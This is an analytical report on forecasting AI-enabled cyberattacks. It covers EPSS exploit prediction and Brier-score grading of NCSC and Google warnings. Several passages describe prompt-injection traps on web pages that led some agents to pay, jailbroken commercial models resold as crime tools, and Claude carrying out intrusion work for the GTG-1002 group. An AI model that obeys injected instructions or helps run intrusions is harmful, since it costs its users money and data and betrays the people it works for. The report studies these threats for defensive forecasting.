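A defender who sees a restricted model gain a dangerous ability in January can therefore expect a downloadable equivalent between about May and August. But attacks may come earlier or later than that, as two of Check Point's cases show. The attacks on Mexican agencies began about three months after Anthropic detected GTG-1002, and the attacker used the same commercial product as that group. The attacker did not have to wait for an open model, because the safeguards on the closed one had failed. EvilTokens did its main work in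 spring 2026 with open models released in 2024. By then, the ability to read stolen email and imitate its author had been freely available for more than a year.

The tests behind the clock also leave out much of what adoption requires. Some are short, self-contained problems. According to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*, one of the institute's two methods used 70 tasks in areas such as cryptography and web exploitation. A criminal also has to supply the hardware, connect the model to attack tools, notice when it is wrong and find a way to profit. The forum users Hughes and colleagues studied complained that the open models they ran themselves were slow, demanding and less useful than commercial ones.

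### Two techniques, different answers

Indirect prompt injection and AI-run intrusion are both real attacks with working demonstrations, but attackers have different reasons to adopt them:

| Question | Indirect prompt injection | AI-run intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Do the victims exist? | Only where AI agents can reach money or valuable data | Yes, any organization with a poorly defended network |
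| What does a newcomer need? | Very little, since an attack can be a few sentences | Access to a capable model, and enough skill to check its work |
| Can it scale? | One page can reach every agent that visits, but few may come | One person can run several intrusions at once |
| What slows it down? | Agents that ignore the instruction or can't pay | False results, account bans, turning stolen data into money |
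| Who can stop it? | The agent's developer, for all of its users at once | Each victim separately, and AI companies when attackers use their models |
| What limits growth? | The number of agents with authority to spend or share data | Competition for victims who can pay or whose data will sell |

Because criminals are averse to work, they have more reason to adopt AI-run intrusion than indirect prompt injection. Indirect prompt injection would require them to replace deceiving people, which still pays well. AI-run intrusion lets them keep the methods they already know and do less of the work, as the GTG-1002 group did.

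Rough arithmetic shows how much prompt injection depends on the number of suitable agents. The tools that Proofpoint found for sale cost from about $150 a month, and the fake software license that Zscaler described cost $3. A criminal who combined the two would need 50 payments a month to cover the subscription. If agents followed the injected instructions 1.6% of the time, the rate in the tests on instructions from real web pages, that would take about 3,100 visits from agents able to pay. At the rate in Zscaler's tests, where 4 of 26 models paid, it would take about 325. Neither rate comes from real purchases, but at either rate the attack can't turn a profit until many agents with spending power browse the web.

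That could change quickly, because newcomers face almost no other barrier. Hughes and colleagues found no practical discussion of attacks on companies' AI systems, apart from some minor talk of easily exploited AI-built websites. They suggest this may be because most companies haven't yet managed to automate their work with agents, and they expect new criminal markets to appear when companies do. Forecasters should therefore track how many agents can spend money without a person's approval. One confirmed theft through such an agent would be better evidence that attacks will become common than many more hidden instructions that no agent obeyed.

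AI-run intrusion already has victims and repeat users, so it should get the higher forecast for the next year. It is still unclear whether it will spread to people who couldn't have carried out an intrusion without AI. A service that runs the whole break-in for an unskilled buyer would be good evidence of that spread, especially if competing sellers began to cut their prices. EvilTokens offers something similar for email fraud, but the person behind the Mexican attacks still had to direct the work through more than a thousand prompts.

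## How exploitation of software flaws is predicted

Attackers' incentives help a forecaster rank techniques, but they don't yield a checkable probability. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) publishes such probabilities every day for ordinary software flaws. For each flaw in the CVE List, the public catalog that numbers known flaws, EPSS estimates the chance that somebody will try to exploit it within the next 30 days. A month later, anyone with records of attacks can check the scores' accuracy.

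### How EPSS learns

*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version in detail. Four organizations, including the security companies Fortinet and GreyNoise, supplied records from network sensors and honeypots. The records show which flaws had exploitation attempts on which days. An attempt counts even if it fails or the target doesn't have the flaw. Between July 2016 and December 2022, the sensors recorded attempts to exploit 12,243 flaws.

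The model used 1,477 inputs for each flaw, such as its age, the software's maker, words in its description, published exploit code and mentions on Twitter. It consists of many decision trees, each of which sorts flaws by their inputs and corrects errors made by earlier trees. The researchers trained it on data up to the end of October 2022. They scored every flaw as it stood on 1 December and compared the scores with the exploitation attempts the sensors recorded over the next 30 days. The training data included nothing from December, so the test fairly imitated a real forecast.

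EPSS grew out of work that Jacobs and Romanosky presented in 2019. FIRST, an international association of security response teams, hosts the group that oversees EPSS.

| Version | First scores | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | January 2021 | 16 inputs, simple enough for a spreadsheet; predicted exploitation within a year of publication |
| 2 | March 2022 | More than 1,000 inputs, decision trees and a 30-day window |
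| 3 | March 2023 | More sources of attack data and more inputs |
| 4 | March 2025 | Malware activity, detections on individual computers and mentions on hundreds of websites |
| 5 | June 2026 | Better tuning and better recognition of exploit code |

The 30-day window came from users, who decide what to fix in each monthly round of updates and had little use for a one-year forecast.

Empirical Security, which now builds EPSS, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5 scored 0.633 on data from May 2026, while version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. The score measures how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, and a perfect ranking would score 1. These scores can't be compared directly with the 0.779 that version 3 scored in its own test on 2022 data, because the sensors have changed since then and a smaller share of flaws drew exploitation attempts in the 2026 data. The smaller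 share lowers the score a random ranking would get, from about 0.04 on the 2022 data to 0.025 on the 2026 data.

### Coverage and efficiency

Security teams usually judge a forecast by its coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that the forecast flagged for fixing. Efficiency is the share of the flaws the teams fixed that attackers went on to exploit.

Suppose a company's software has 1,000 flaws and attackers will exploit 50 of them next month. The company fixes the 100 with the highest scores, and 30 of those are among the 50. Coverage is 30 out of 50, or 60%, and efficiency is 30 out of 100, or 30%. If the company had picked 100 flaws at random, it would have fixed about five of the 50, for a coverage of 10% and an efficiency of 5%. Fixing all 1,000 would bring coverage to 100% but leave efficiency at 5%.

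The test in December 2022 compared EPSS with several simple rules:

| Flaws to fix | Share of all flaws | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker needs no account | 70% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
| Attacker can run code | 17% | 48% | 11.4% |
| In CISA's catalog of exploited flaws | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| In Metasploit, a free attack framework | 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| EPSS version 3 score of 0.36 or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |

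Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* gives the latest figures of this kind, comparing version 4 with a common policy of fixing every flaw that scores 7 or more on CVSS, the standard severity scale. That policy covered 74.6% of the flaws that attackers tried to exploit in the following 30 days, but it required fixing half of all flaws, with an efficiency of about 6%. EPSS reached roughly the same coverage by selecting 6% of flaws, with an efficiency of 47%.

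These results are impressive, but EPSS mostly predicts that attackers will keep targeting flaws they already target. In December 2022 alone, attackers tried to exploit nearly 8,000 flaws, about two thirds of all those on which the sensors had recorded an attempt in six and a half years. A forecaster with one sighting of a new technique has to predict when attacks will start, which is harder.

### Which signals carry weight

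Jacobs and colleagues measured how much each input moved the scores and found that published exploit code had the most influence of any group of inputs. The most influential single input was the number of references in a flaw's CVE record, which are links to advisories, fixes and write-ups. Many links suggest that the flaw is getting a lot of attention. Descriptions that mention remote attackers or code execution came next, followed by exploit code in Exploit-DB, a public archive. Counts of Twitter posts were not among the top four, although Shimizu and Hashimoto (2025), in *Vulnerability Management Chaining*, cite earlier work in which Twitter discussion revealed exploits before the usual threat intelligence did.

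Exploit code may be losing some of its value as a signal. VulnCheck (2026), a company that tracks exploitation, counted more than 14,400 exploits for flaws with 2025 CVE numbers. Same-year exploit coverage rose 16.5%, and much of the growth came from AI-generated code, some of which doesn't work. EPSS registers that exploit code exists but, as *FORGE* (2026) points out, doesn't test it. If anyone can generate a plausible-looking exploit in minutes, code will appear for many flaws that attackers never exploit, and the likelihood ratio for published code will fall. Version 5 of EPSS is meant to address this by sorting published code more carefully.

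Attackers may be exploiting a flaw even if no exploit code for it is available. About a third of the 2025 flaws that ransomware gangs used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026.

### How many flaws attackers exploit

Federal agencies must fix each flaw that enters CISA's catalog, typically within two to three weeks. Shimizu and Hashimoto note that the catalog can miss targeted attacks that nobody has publicly confirmed. VulnCheck keeps a larger list and dates each flaw by the first public report of exploitation.

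The two lists differ in coverage. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) looked up exploited flaws in both. CISA had listed 72% of those in products from 13 large American organizations, but only 6% of those in Chinese products, many of which are home routers and cameras. CISA's catalog is meant to protect government networks, so a low count there is weak evidence about attacks on households.

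Estimates of the share of flaws that attackers exploit differ by a factor of almost 20:

| What counts as exploited | Flaws | Share exploited |
|---|---|---|
| Any attempt that EPSS's sensors saw from July 2016 to December 2022 | 192,035 published by the end of 2022 | 6.4% |
| A listing by CISA or VulnCheck by October 2026 | 103,229 published from January 2024 to March 2026 | 1.6% |
| A listing by CISA within 210 days of publication | 38,460 published from mid-March to December 2025 | 0.34% |

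The periods also differ, so the definition doesn't explain the whole gap. The sensors can't distinguish a criminal's attempt from a researcher's, though Jacobs and colleagues doubt that researchers account for much of the activity.

VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) divides the number of flaws with first evidence of exploitation in a six-month period, whatever their age, by the number of flaws published in that period. This ratio was 1.4% for the first half of 2026, down from 1.9% a year earlier. It can fall while attacks rise, and that seems to have happened. VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, about 12% more than the 2025 average of 442 per half-year (884 for the full year).

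### How soon the first attack comes

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) measures the time from a flaw's publication to the earliest evidence of exploitation:

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| By the day of publication | 29% | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days later | 9% | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days later | 26% | 32% |
| More than a year later | 36% | 30% |

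The second row is the most worrying because 75 flaws had their first known attack between one day and one month after publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 80 in all of 2025. Attackers may have become faster, but more flaws were also published, and security companies may have reported attacks sooner. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* reports that the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to VulnCheck's list fell from 120 days to 80.

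Other companies' figures sound far more alarming. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that Google's average time to exploit was 63 days in 2018 and has since turned negative, which means that attacks now come, on average, before the date Google counts from. That can't be true of the flaws on VulnCheck's list, because in the first half of 2026, 11% of them had their first known attack more than four years after publication, which alone would add over 150 days to the average. Google's set presumably has far fewer old flaws.

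Rapid7 (2026), another security company, measures the time until a flaw enters CISA's catalog, so its figure also depends on how quickly CISA adds flaws. Rapid7 counted 146 newly disclosed high-severity flaws with confirmed exploitation in 2025, up from 71 in 2024.

All of these measurements end when evidence of an attack becomes public, which can be well after the attack. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tracked what 16 providers of threat intelligence reported about six serious flaws. For a flaw in the file-transfer program MOVEit, the first internet addresses of attackers appeared 30 days after the flaw was published. Five days later, the number of addresses reported had jumped from 44% to 98% of the eventual total. The jump shows when providers published the addresses, not when the attackers struck, but to a forecaster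 watching those feeds it would have looked like a surge in attacks.

### Does EPSS see the first attack coming?

Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues give the harshest assessment of EPSS in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025). They took the 1,226 flaws then in CISA's catalog and looked up each one's EPSS score at the start of every month before CISA listed it. Fewer than 20% had ever reached 0.5, and 22% had no earlier score. *FORGE* cites two other studies that also found low or missing scores when flaws entered the catalog. Critics conclude that EPSS mostly detects exploitation that has already begun. This is plausible because a listing in CISA's catalog is one of EPSS's inputs.

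However, 0.5 is too strict a test. If 10,000 flaws each have a 1% chance of exploitation and 100 each have a 60% chance, attackers will exploit about 100 of the first group and 60 of the second. More than 60% of the exploited flaws will have had a score of 0.01, even though every score was correct. The study also used only one score a month, so it missed any rise in the final weeks before exploitation, and it covered only versions 1 to 3, so it didn't test the current system. No version of EPSS could have scored a zero-day, such as the one criminals apparently developed with AI in 2026, before it became public.

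It makes more sense to fix the amount of work and count how many attacks each method catches. *Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) did this for version 4. It reconstructed each flaw's scores 30 days after publication, removed the flaws that CISA had already listed, and used each method to pick 5% of the rest. For flaws published between mid-March and December 2025, CISA listed 40 more over the following 180 days. EPSS had picked 16 of them and CVSS had picked 5, while random choice would have picked two.

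A place in the top 5% therefore had a likelihood ratio of about eight, somewhat better than the 5.2 for published exploit code in the earlier data. But the base rate was only 0.1%, so fewer than 1% of the 1,919 flaws that EPSS picked entered the catalog in that time. Efficiency was much higher in the company's own test, at 47%, mainly because that test counted every attempt on every flaw, old or new.

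Of 11 flaws from the first three months of 2026, EPSS caught 3 and CVSS caught 4. These are too few cases to show that EPSS got worse, since the 95% interval for its coverage runs from 6% to 61% and includes the 40% from the earlier period. The CVSS result also depended on luck. Most of the flaws it selected were tied at 9.8, and breaking the tie differently could have changed its count to anywhere from 1 to 5.

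Timing is a bigger problem than ranking. Of the 132 flaws from 2025 that CISA listed within 210 days, 92 were already in the catalog by day 30, before the forecast in this test. It can also be hard to tell a prediction from a late observation. One of the other 40 flaws had an EPSS score of 0.035 a week after publication and 0.638 by day 30, about seven weeks before CISA listed it. Attackers may already have been exploiting it when the score rose.

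Koscinski and colleagues also compared EPSS with CVSS and two other scoring systems on 600 Microsoft flaws from 2024. Only five flaws ranked in the top 100 under all four systems. Agreement on categories was no better than chance, with kappa between −0.01 and 0.03. Some disagreement is expected because CVSS rates how bad an attack would be, while EPSS rates how likely one is. The way the researchers grouped the scores also lowered kappa, since nearly all EPSS scores fell into the bottom tenth of the scale. Even so, a company that switched systems would end up fixing very different flaws.

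Critics also complain that EPSS learns from private data. Outsiders can download every daily score and compare it with public lists, as Martinuz and Ceravolo did, but they can't inspect the sensor records or rebuild the model. They therefore have to trust the company that reported the 23% improvement in version 5, which also sells support for EPSS.

The public data used for prediction is also becoming less complete. Since April 2026, the American vulnerability database has prioritized exploited flaws and critical software when adding details such as severity, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. EPSS can get some of those details elsewhere, but it can't score a flaw that has no CVE record. Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 publicly known flaws without one on 5 October 2026.

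### Did AI-found flaws feed attackers?

When AI began finding large numbers of software flaws, many people feared that each disclosure would give attackers another way into their targets' systems. Mosk tested this with Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic gave selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model was much better than publicly available models at finding and exploiting flaws.

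Mosk compared 13 Glasswing members, including Microsoft, Google and Apple, with 267 Chinese firms that Anthropic's rules barred from using its models. The method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in disclosures at the Chinese firms from the change at the members, on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. Disclosures did move in parallel in the months before the members got access, and a test using a pretend launch date a year earlier found no effect.

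Members' disclosures rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or 36 extra flaws per member per month. The share that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, about two thirds of the earlier rate of 1.4%. The number exploited did not change relative to a second comparison group of 26 large firms outside China.

Most of the fall in the exploited share comes from the increase in published flaws, not from better defence. Before the launch, the 13 members together published about 380 flaws a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of those within three months, or 1.7%. Adding 470 flaws that attackers ignore would lower the share to under 0.8% without preventing any attacks. Mosk calls this dilution, and describes the fall as "suggestive rather than established". Compared with the Chinese firms, the fall was statistically significant over one month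 but not over three. Compared with the 26 other firms, it was significant over three months but not over one.

The unchanged number of exploited flaws is the more useful result for a forecaster, but it is imprecise and rules out only a doubling, not a moderate rise or fall. The Chinese comparison is weak on exploitation because evidence of attacks on Chinese products takes a median of 175 days to appear, and only eight of those firms' flaws had known attacks within three months. The members' own security teams also detect some of the attacks. Above all, attackers didn't have Mythos Preview during the study. Open-weight models that can turn published fixes into working exploits could make the extra disclosures more dangerous than they were then.

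VulnCheck's figures agree so far. It found evidence of exploitation for 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI tools, or 1.3%, which is close to the share for flaws in general. VulnCheck also traced only 126 published flaws to Glasswing's more than 23,000 findings, and one of them had a confirmed attack. Mosk's estimate of 470 a month is much higher because it covers the whole rise in members' disclosures, including those not credited to the program. The thousands of findings still unpublished could be exploited at a different rate.

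EPSS gave the additional flaws about the same probability of exploitation as earlier ones, so the expected number of attacks rose along with disclosures, but the observed number stayed roughly level. Early scores rely heavily on what a flaw looks like. In the past, people often discovered a serious flaw because somebody was already attacking it. A model that scans code finds flaws that no attacker has noticed, but the inputs to EPSS can look the same in both cases.

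### What carries over to new AI attacks

Flaws in AI products can have CVE numbers, like other software flaws, and EPSS scores the ones that do. VulnCheck already lists exploited flaws in AI agents and in the gateways that connect software to models. But an agent that obeys a hidden instruction may be working as designed, with no specific flaw to number or fix.

Forecasters can predict attacks of that kind, and test their predictions, the way EPSS does. They can name a verifiable event, set a deadline, give a probability, and use only evidence available on the day of the forecast. They can also compare their results with those of a simple rule, and score predictions of first attacks separately from predictions that existing attacks will continue.

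Forecasters of AI misuse can't borrow the model because it needs more labelled outcomes than they have. The study behind version 1 had 921 exploited flaws for 16 inputs, or about 58 per input, and a common rule of thumb is to have at least ten. In a comparison class of 20 earlier techniques, only two led to waves, which is too few for even one input. The 2026 reports contain no confirmed theft through indirect prompt injection, so there are no positive outcomes of that kind to use.

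More monitoring would help only if the monitors could recognise an attack. EPSS's sensors mostly rely on signatures, which are known patterns in network traffic that identify attempts to exploit a particular flaw. Prompt injections have no fixed wording, and whether an instruction is an attack depends on the context. Without agreement on which events count as attacks, a forecaster could collect millions of records from AI agents and still have very few labelled examples to learn from.

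## Checking earlier warnings of AI misuse against what happened

Anyone can check an EPSS score a month later, because it comes with an event, a deadline and a probability. Most warnings about AI misuse lack at least one of the three, so they are hard to prove wrong and earn little credit if they turn out to be right.

### Scoring a warning

A warning that AI attacks will grow leaves open how much, by when and according to whose count. A forecast such as "There is a 20% chance of at least 100 confirmed thefts through AI agents by the end of 2027" gives a number and a date, but still leaves open who confirms the thefts.

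Forecasters often score probabilities with a method that Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist, published in 1950. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an attack an 80% chance:

- If it happens, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04.
- If it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64.

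A forecaster's overall score is the average over all their forecasts, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, but for rare events that score is far too easy to beat. If one technique in ten leads to an attack wave, a forecaster who gives every technique a 10% chance scores 0.09, and one who gives every technique a 0% chance scores 0.10.

People who judge warnings informally tend to count only the hits. Suppose 100 new techniques appear, 10 of them lead to waves, and a security company warned about 60:

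| | A wave followed | No wave followed |
|---|---|---|
| The company warned | 9 | 51 |
| The company did not warn | 1 | 39 |

The company can truthfully claim to have foreseen nine out of ten waves. But only 15% of its warnings came true, compared with the 10% expected from random warnings. Its warnings have a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, no better than that of a public proof of concept in Symantec's data.

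The bottom row is usually missing because nobody publishes a list of the techniques they decided not to warn about. It is also missing for the warnings graded here, so grading them can show whether particular forecasts came true, but not whether the forecasters can tell which rare techniques will become common.

### Britain's official forecasts

Forecasts from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, are unusually easy to check because its assessments use probability words with fixed meanings. On the British government's scale, "unlikely" means 25 to 35%, "likely" 55 to 75%, "highly likely" 80 to 90% and "almost certain" at least 95%.

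In January 2024, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* forecast that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. That gives a probability and a deadline but no measure. The obvious candidates are the agency's own annual counts. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reported the latest ones, and the others come from the agency's earlier reviews:

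| Year to the end of August | Reports received | Incidents that needed the agency's support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

The number of serious incidents, shown in the last column, had more than doubled by autumn 2025, so the forecast would have looked like a striking success if graded on that column then. A year later the number had fallen from 204 to 80, which was below where it started, though the drop is so steep that a change in how the agency classifies incidents may explain some of it. The other two columns never supported the forecast.

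Even a clear fall in attacks would not refute the forecast, because the agency predicted AI's effect on attacks, not their total number. Without AI, there might have been even fewer. The assessment treats increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks as a sign that attackers have harnessed AI, but this is a poor test because attacks can increase for many other reasons. Within months, the agency's annual review (NCSC, 2024) stated as fact that criminals were using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks.

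The narrower judgments in the same document are more useful. The agency thought more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025, and the public record supports this, since the first malware to query AI in live operations and the first intrusions run by AI date from 2025. It also expected AI to give state groups "minimal uplift" in lateral movement, which means working through a network after breaking in. That is hard to reconcile with GTG-1002, in which Claude did much of this work 20 months later. So at least one of the agency's errors was to underestimate the threat.

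In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, the NCSC thought it highly likely that skilled criminals would focus on getting around the safeguards of existing models to sell AI tools as a service. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described one such service, Xanthorox, whose sellers advertised an independent model but relied on jailbroken commercial ones. The forecast was right, but not very daring, because criminals had been selling chatbots for crime since 2023.

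The agency also expected that AI would "almost certainly" shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation. How well this forecast held up depends on the measure. VulnCheck's median time to list an exploited flaw fell by a third, but the share of exploited flaws first attacked within a month of publication didn't change.

The agency's most interesting forecast was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely "to 2027". In November 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reported that Google had found a framework that exploited patched flaws without human input. It is unclear whether this counts, because exploitation is only one stage of an attack and people could reasonably disagree about whether attacks on flaws with an available fix are "advanced". It is also unclear whether the deadline is the start or the end of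 2027. If such an attack does happen in time, the forecast will not have been simply wrong, because "unlikely" left a chance of about 30%. Its Brier score would be 0.49, compared with 0.09 if no such attack happens.

Headlines often omit or change these probabilities. In its newest forecast, the agency considers it "highly likely" that attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. The headline of NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, gives no probability and describes the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on infrastructure within two years. Constantin's headline uses "likely", a lower band on the official scale. If no such attack happens, many people will remember a failed prediction, even though the assessment allowed for a 10 to 20% chance of that.

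The agency also does not seem to check its earlier forecasts against what happened. The 2025 assessment builds on the 2024 one without evaluating it, and NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* has since extended the forecast period to 2028.

### Google's early indicator

In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group called the first malware with built-in AI an "early indicator" of how threats were evolving. The group said it was only starting to see this kind of activity and expected it "to increase in the future", but it gave no number, date or probability.

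Three months later, the team reported one new malware family of this type, HONESTCUE, which prompts Google's Gemini model for code that downloads and runs a second piece of malware. Google thought one person or a small group was still testing it. The samples dated from September 2025, two months before the warning, so HONESTCUE can't count as a correct forecast. The team had seen no state group achieve a "breakthrough" with AI, and it now expected more "exploratory testing", a weaker claim than its November one.

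By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group was describing attackers' use of AI as "industrial-scale". Most of its evidence concerned uses such as researching targets, looking for flaws and writing code, rather than malware that consults a model while it runs. Two malware families aimed at Ukrainian organizations contained AI-written filler to disguise their purpose, and one of them checked the computer's daylight saving setting in 32 places. Google did not describe either as consulting a model while it ran. PROMPTSPY, which infects Android phones, does consult one. It sends Gemini a description of the screen and taps the location given in the response, though Google named no victims of it.

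Whether the November forecast came true therefore depends on what "this type of activity" meant. If it meant the use of AI in attacks generally, the forecast came true. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a campaign in which AI agents broke into a cloud system and then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of passwords, all in under six hours. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous groups of agents. If the phrase meant malware that consults a model as it runs, which the November report had called new, there was one clear example and no confirmed victim in the first six months.

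Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) can't show what happened after Google's warning, because its customer data ends in June 2025, five months earlier. The researchers collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 of them on their customers' computers. Many of the rest were demonstrations or samples that security teams had uploaded to test their own defenses. Readers who go by the date in the title could mistake the low count for evidence that Google was wrong.

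Unit 42's count provides a baseline. The 12 samples came from five families, none of which Unit 42 describes as querying a model while running. Seven samples were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program partly written with AI, and one was a fake recipe app. A 2026 count on the same computers would be a fair test of what Google expected.

Google similarly predicted in April 2026 that prompt injection attacks on the web would grow in both scale and sophistication. The payment traps Zscaler found in July were more carefully built than most of what Google had seen, which is some support for the prediction about sophistication. To test whether the attacks have grown in scale, Google would have to repeat its scan with the same filter and publish the counts.

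### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published an expert survey that ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Its report linked the danger to AI and to that year's many elections. An early case seemed to confirm the warning within days, when New Hampshire voters received calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary.

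The reviews after the elections were much less alarming. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (2024), Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in elections compiled by the magazine *Wired* and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They argued that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during major elections. Stockwell and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Enabled Influence Operations*, a report from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the result of the American presidential election.

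They also cautioned that there was very little data on how such content affects voters. A deepfake that swayed one voter in a thousand would be undetectable in the results, so "no measurable effect" rules out only large effects. The warnings were right that deepfakes would appear but, on the available evidence, wrong that they would cause serious disruption.

Propaganda outside election campaigns looks much the same. In May 2026, Google still knew of no breakthrough that AI had brought to the influence operations it tracked, though a pro-Russian campaign had apparently used cloned voices to impersonate real journalists.

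### The grades so far

The State of AI Report, an annual review from the investment firm Air Street Capital, predicted in 2025 that a deepfake or an attack by AI agents would trigger the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. Its later piece, *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?*, says the prediction would come true only if the UN Security Council or NATO members met urgently because of a specific attack. A scheduled debate like the one the Council held in September 2025 would not be enough. GTG-1002 led to letters from Congress and briefings by agencies but no emergency session, so Air Street Capital, to its credit, did not count it.

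The prediction included no probability, so it can't be given a Brier score. It also concerns diplomats' behavior as much as attackers', so it could prove wrong even in a year when AI-run intrusions multiply.

In the table, "premature" means that the event hadn't happened at the last check but attackers had moved towards it.

| Warning | What it lacks | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| NCSC, January 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | A measure | Too vague to score |
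| NCSC, January 2024: advanced uses are unlikely before 2025 | A definition of "advanced" | Borne out |
| NCSC, January 2024: AI will help state groups little with lateral movement | A measure of help | Probably wrong |
| Various, early 2024: deepfakes will seriously disrupt that year's elections | A threshold and a probability | Wrong, as far as anyone could measure |
| NCSC, May 2025: criminals will get around models' safeguards to sell AI tools | A number of tools | Borne out |
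| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks are unlikely to 2027 | A definition of "advanced" and an exact deadline | Still open |
| State of AI Report, 2025: an AI attack triggers an emergency NATO or UN debate | A probability | Premature |
| Google, November 2025: AI-using malware will increase | A number, a date and a probability | Too vague to score |
| Google, April 2026: prompt injection will grow in scale and sophistication | A number, a date and a probability | Too vague to score |

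Only two forecasts in the table were both borne out and stated with a probability. If "unlikely" means 30% and "highly likely" means 85%, the NCSC scores 0.09 and 0.02 on them. Both scores are good, but two forecasts are far too few to establish skill, and both were fairly safe.

Vague warnings can usually be repaired. In November 2026 the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the number of cyber incidents", as Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported. "Real prospect" isn't on the official scale, and "the coming months" could end at any time. A version that people could score would be:

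*There is a 30% chance that the NCSC will rate more than 204 incidents as nationally significant between 1 September 2026 and 31 August 2027, by the definition it used in 2026.*

The figure of 204 comes from the agency's highest recent count, since a lower number would hardly be unprecedented. The 30% is a placeholder for Horne's estimate. Recording that estimate would be informative, because the count would have to rise to more than two and a half times its latest level for the forecast to come true.

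Google's expectation that AI-using malware would "increase in the future" could have become:

*There is an 80% chance that, by 5 November 2026, security companies will have documented at least three new malware families that consult a language model while running and that attackers have used on real victims.*

Halfway through that year, Google's own reports would have contained at most one candidate. Readers would have known in May that the narrow forecast was likely to fail, even though AI-assisted attacks in general were increasing.

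### Why warnings fail

The best-known study of a missed warning is Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). The United States had broken Japan's diplomatic code and had a good deal of evidence that war was near. Wohlstetter argued that the evidence pointing to Pearl Harbor, which she called signals, was buried in noise, meaning evidence that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. Some of the noise suggested an attack on the Soviet Union or Southeast Asia, and commanders in Hawaii worried about sabotage. The signals became obvious only after the attack, when people knew which evidence mattered. For example, Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu exactly where ships lay in the harbor, but it had also asked for reports on ships in other ports.

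Much of the evidence before the attack on Pearl Harbor was nearly as likely whether the target was Hawaii or somewhere else, so it did little to show which. The same difficulty arose in August 2025, when ESET announced PromptLock and Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code to steal data. The thefts now look like the forerunner of the AI-run intrusions of 2026, but at the time PromptLock looked just as much like a forerunner.

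More sensitive warning systems don't solve the problem, as Richard Betts explained in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978). An agency that warns more readily will raise more false alarms, and officials who have sat through several of them stop listening. The standard example is Israel in 1973. It partly mobilized that spring in response to Egyptian preparations, at considerable expense, and no attack came. In October the preparations looked like another exercise until it was nearly too late. Betts also thought that leaders' failure to believe or act on warnings caused more disasters than failure to collect information, and he concluded that some intelligence failures are inevitable.

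Most organizations that issue public warnings about AI have an incentive to warn too often. A security agency gets far more blame for missing an attack than for warning of one that never comes. The NCSC published its November warning together with plans for £130 million of new AI-based defenses. That gave the agency a reason to make the warning sound urgent, though it doesn't make the warning false. Officials also acknowledged that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise with the number of flaws AI was finding.

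Warnings can also fail because each observer sees very little. Companies sell or share "feeds", lists of indicators such as the internet addresses and files that attackers use. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared 47 feeds of internet addresses and found that most had little in common. Expensive feeds also overlap little. In *A different cup of TI?*, Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues (2020) compared two leading commercial providers' indicators for 22 groups of attackers that both claimed to track. On average, only 2.5% to 4% of the indicators for a group appeared in both providers' feeds.

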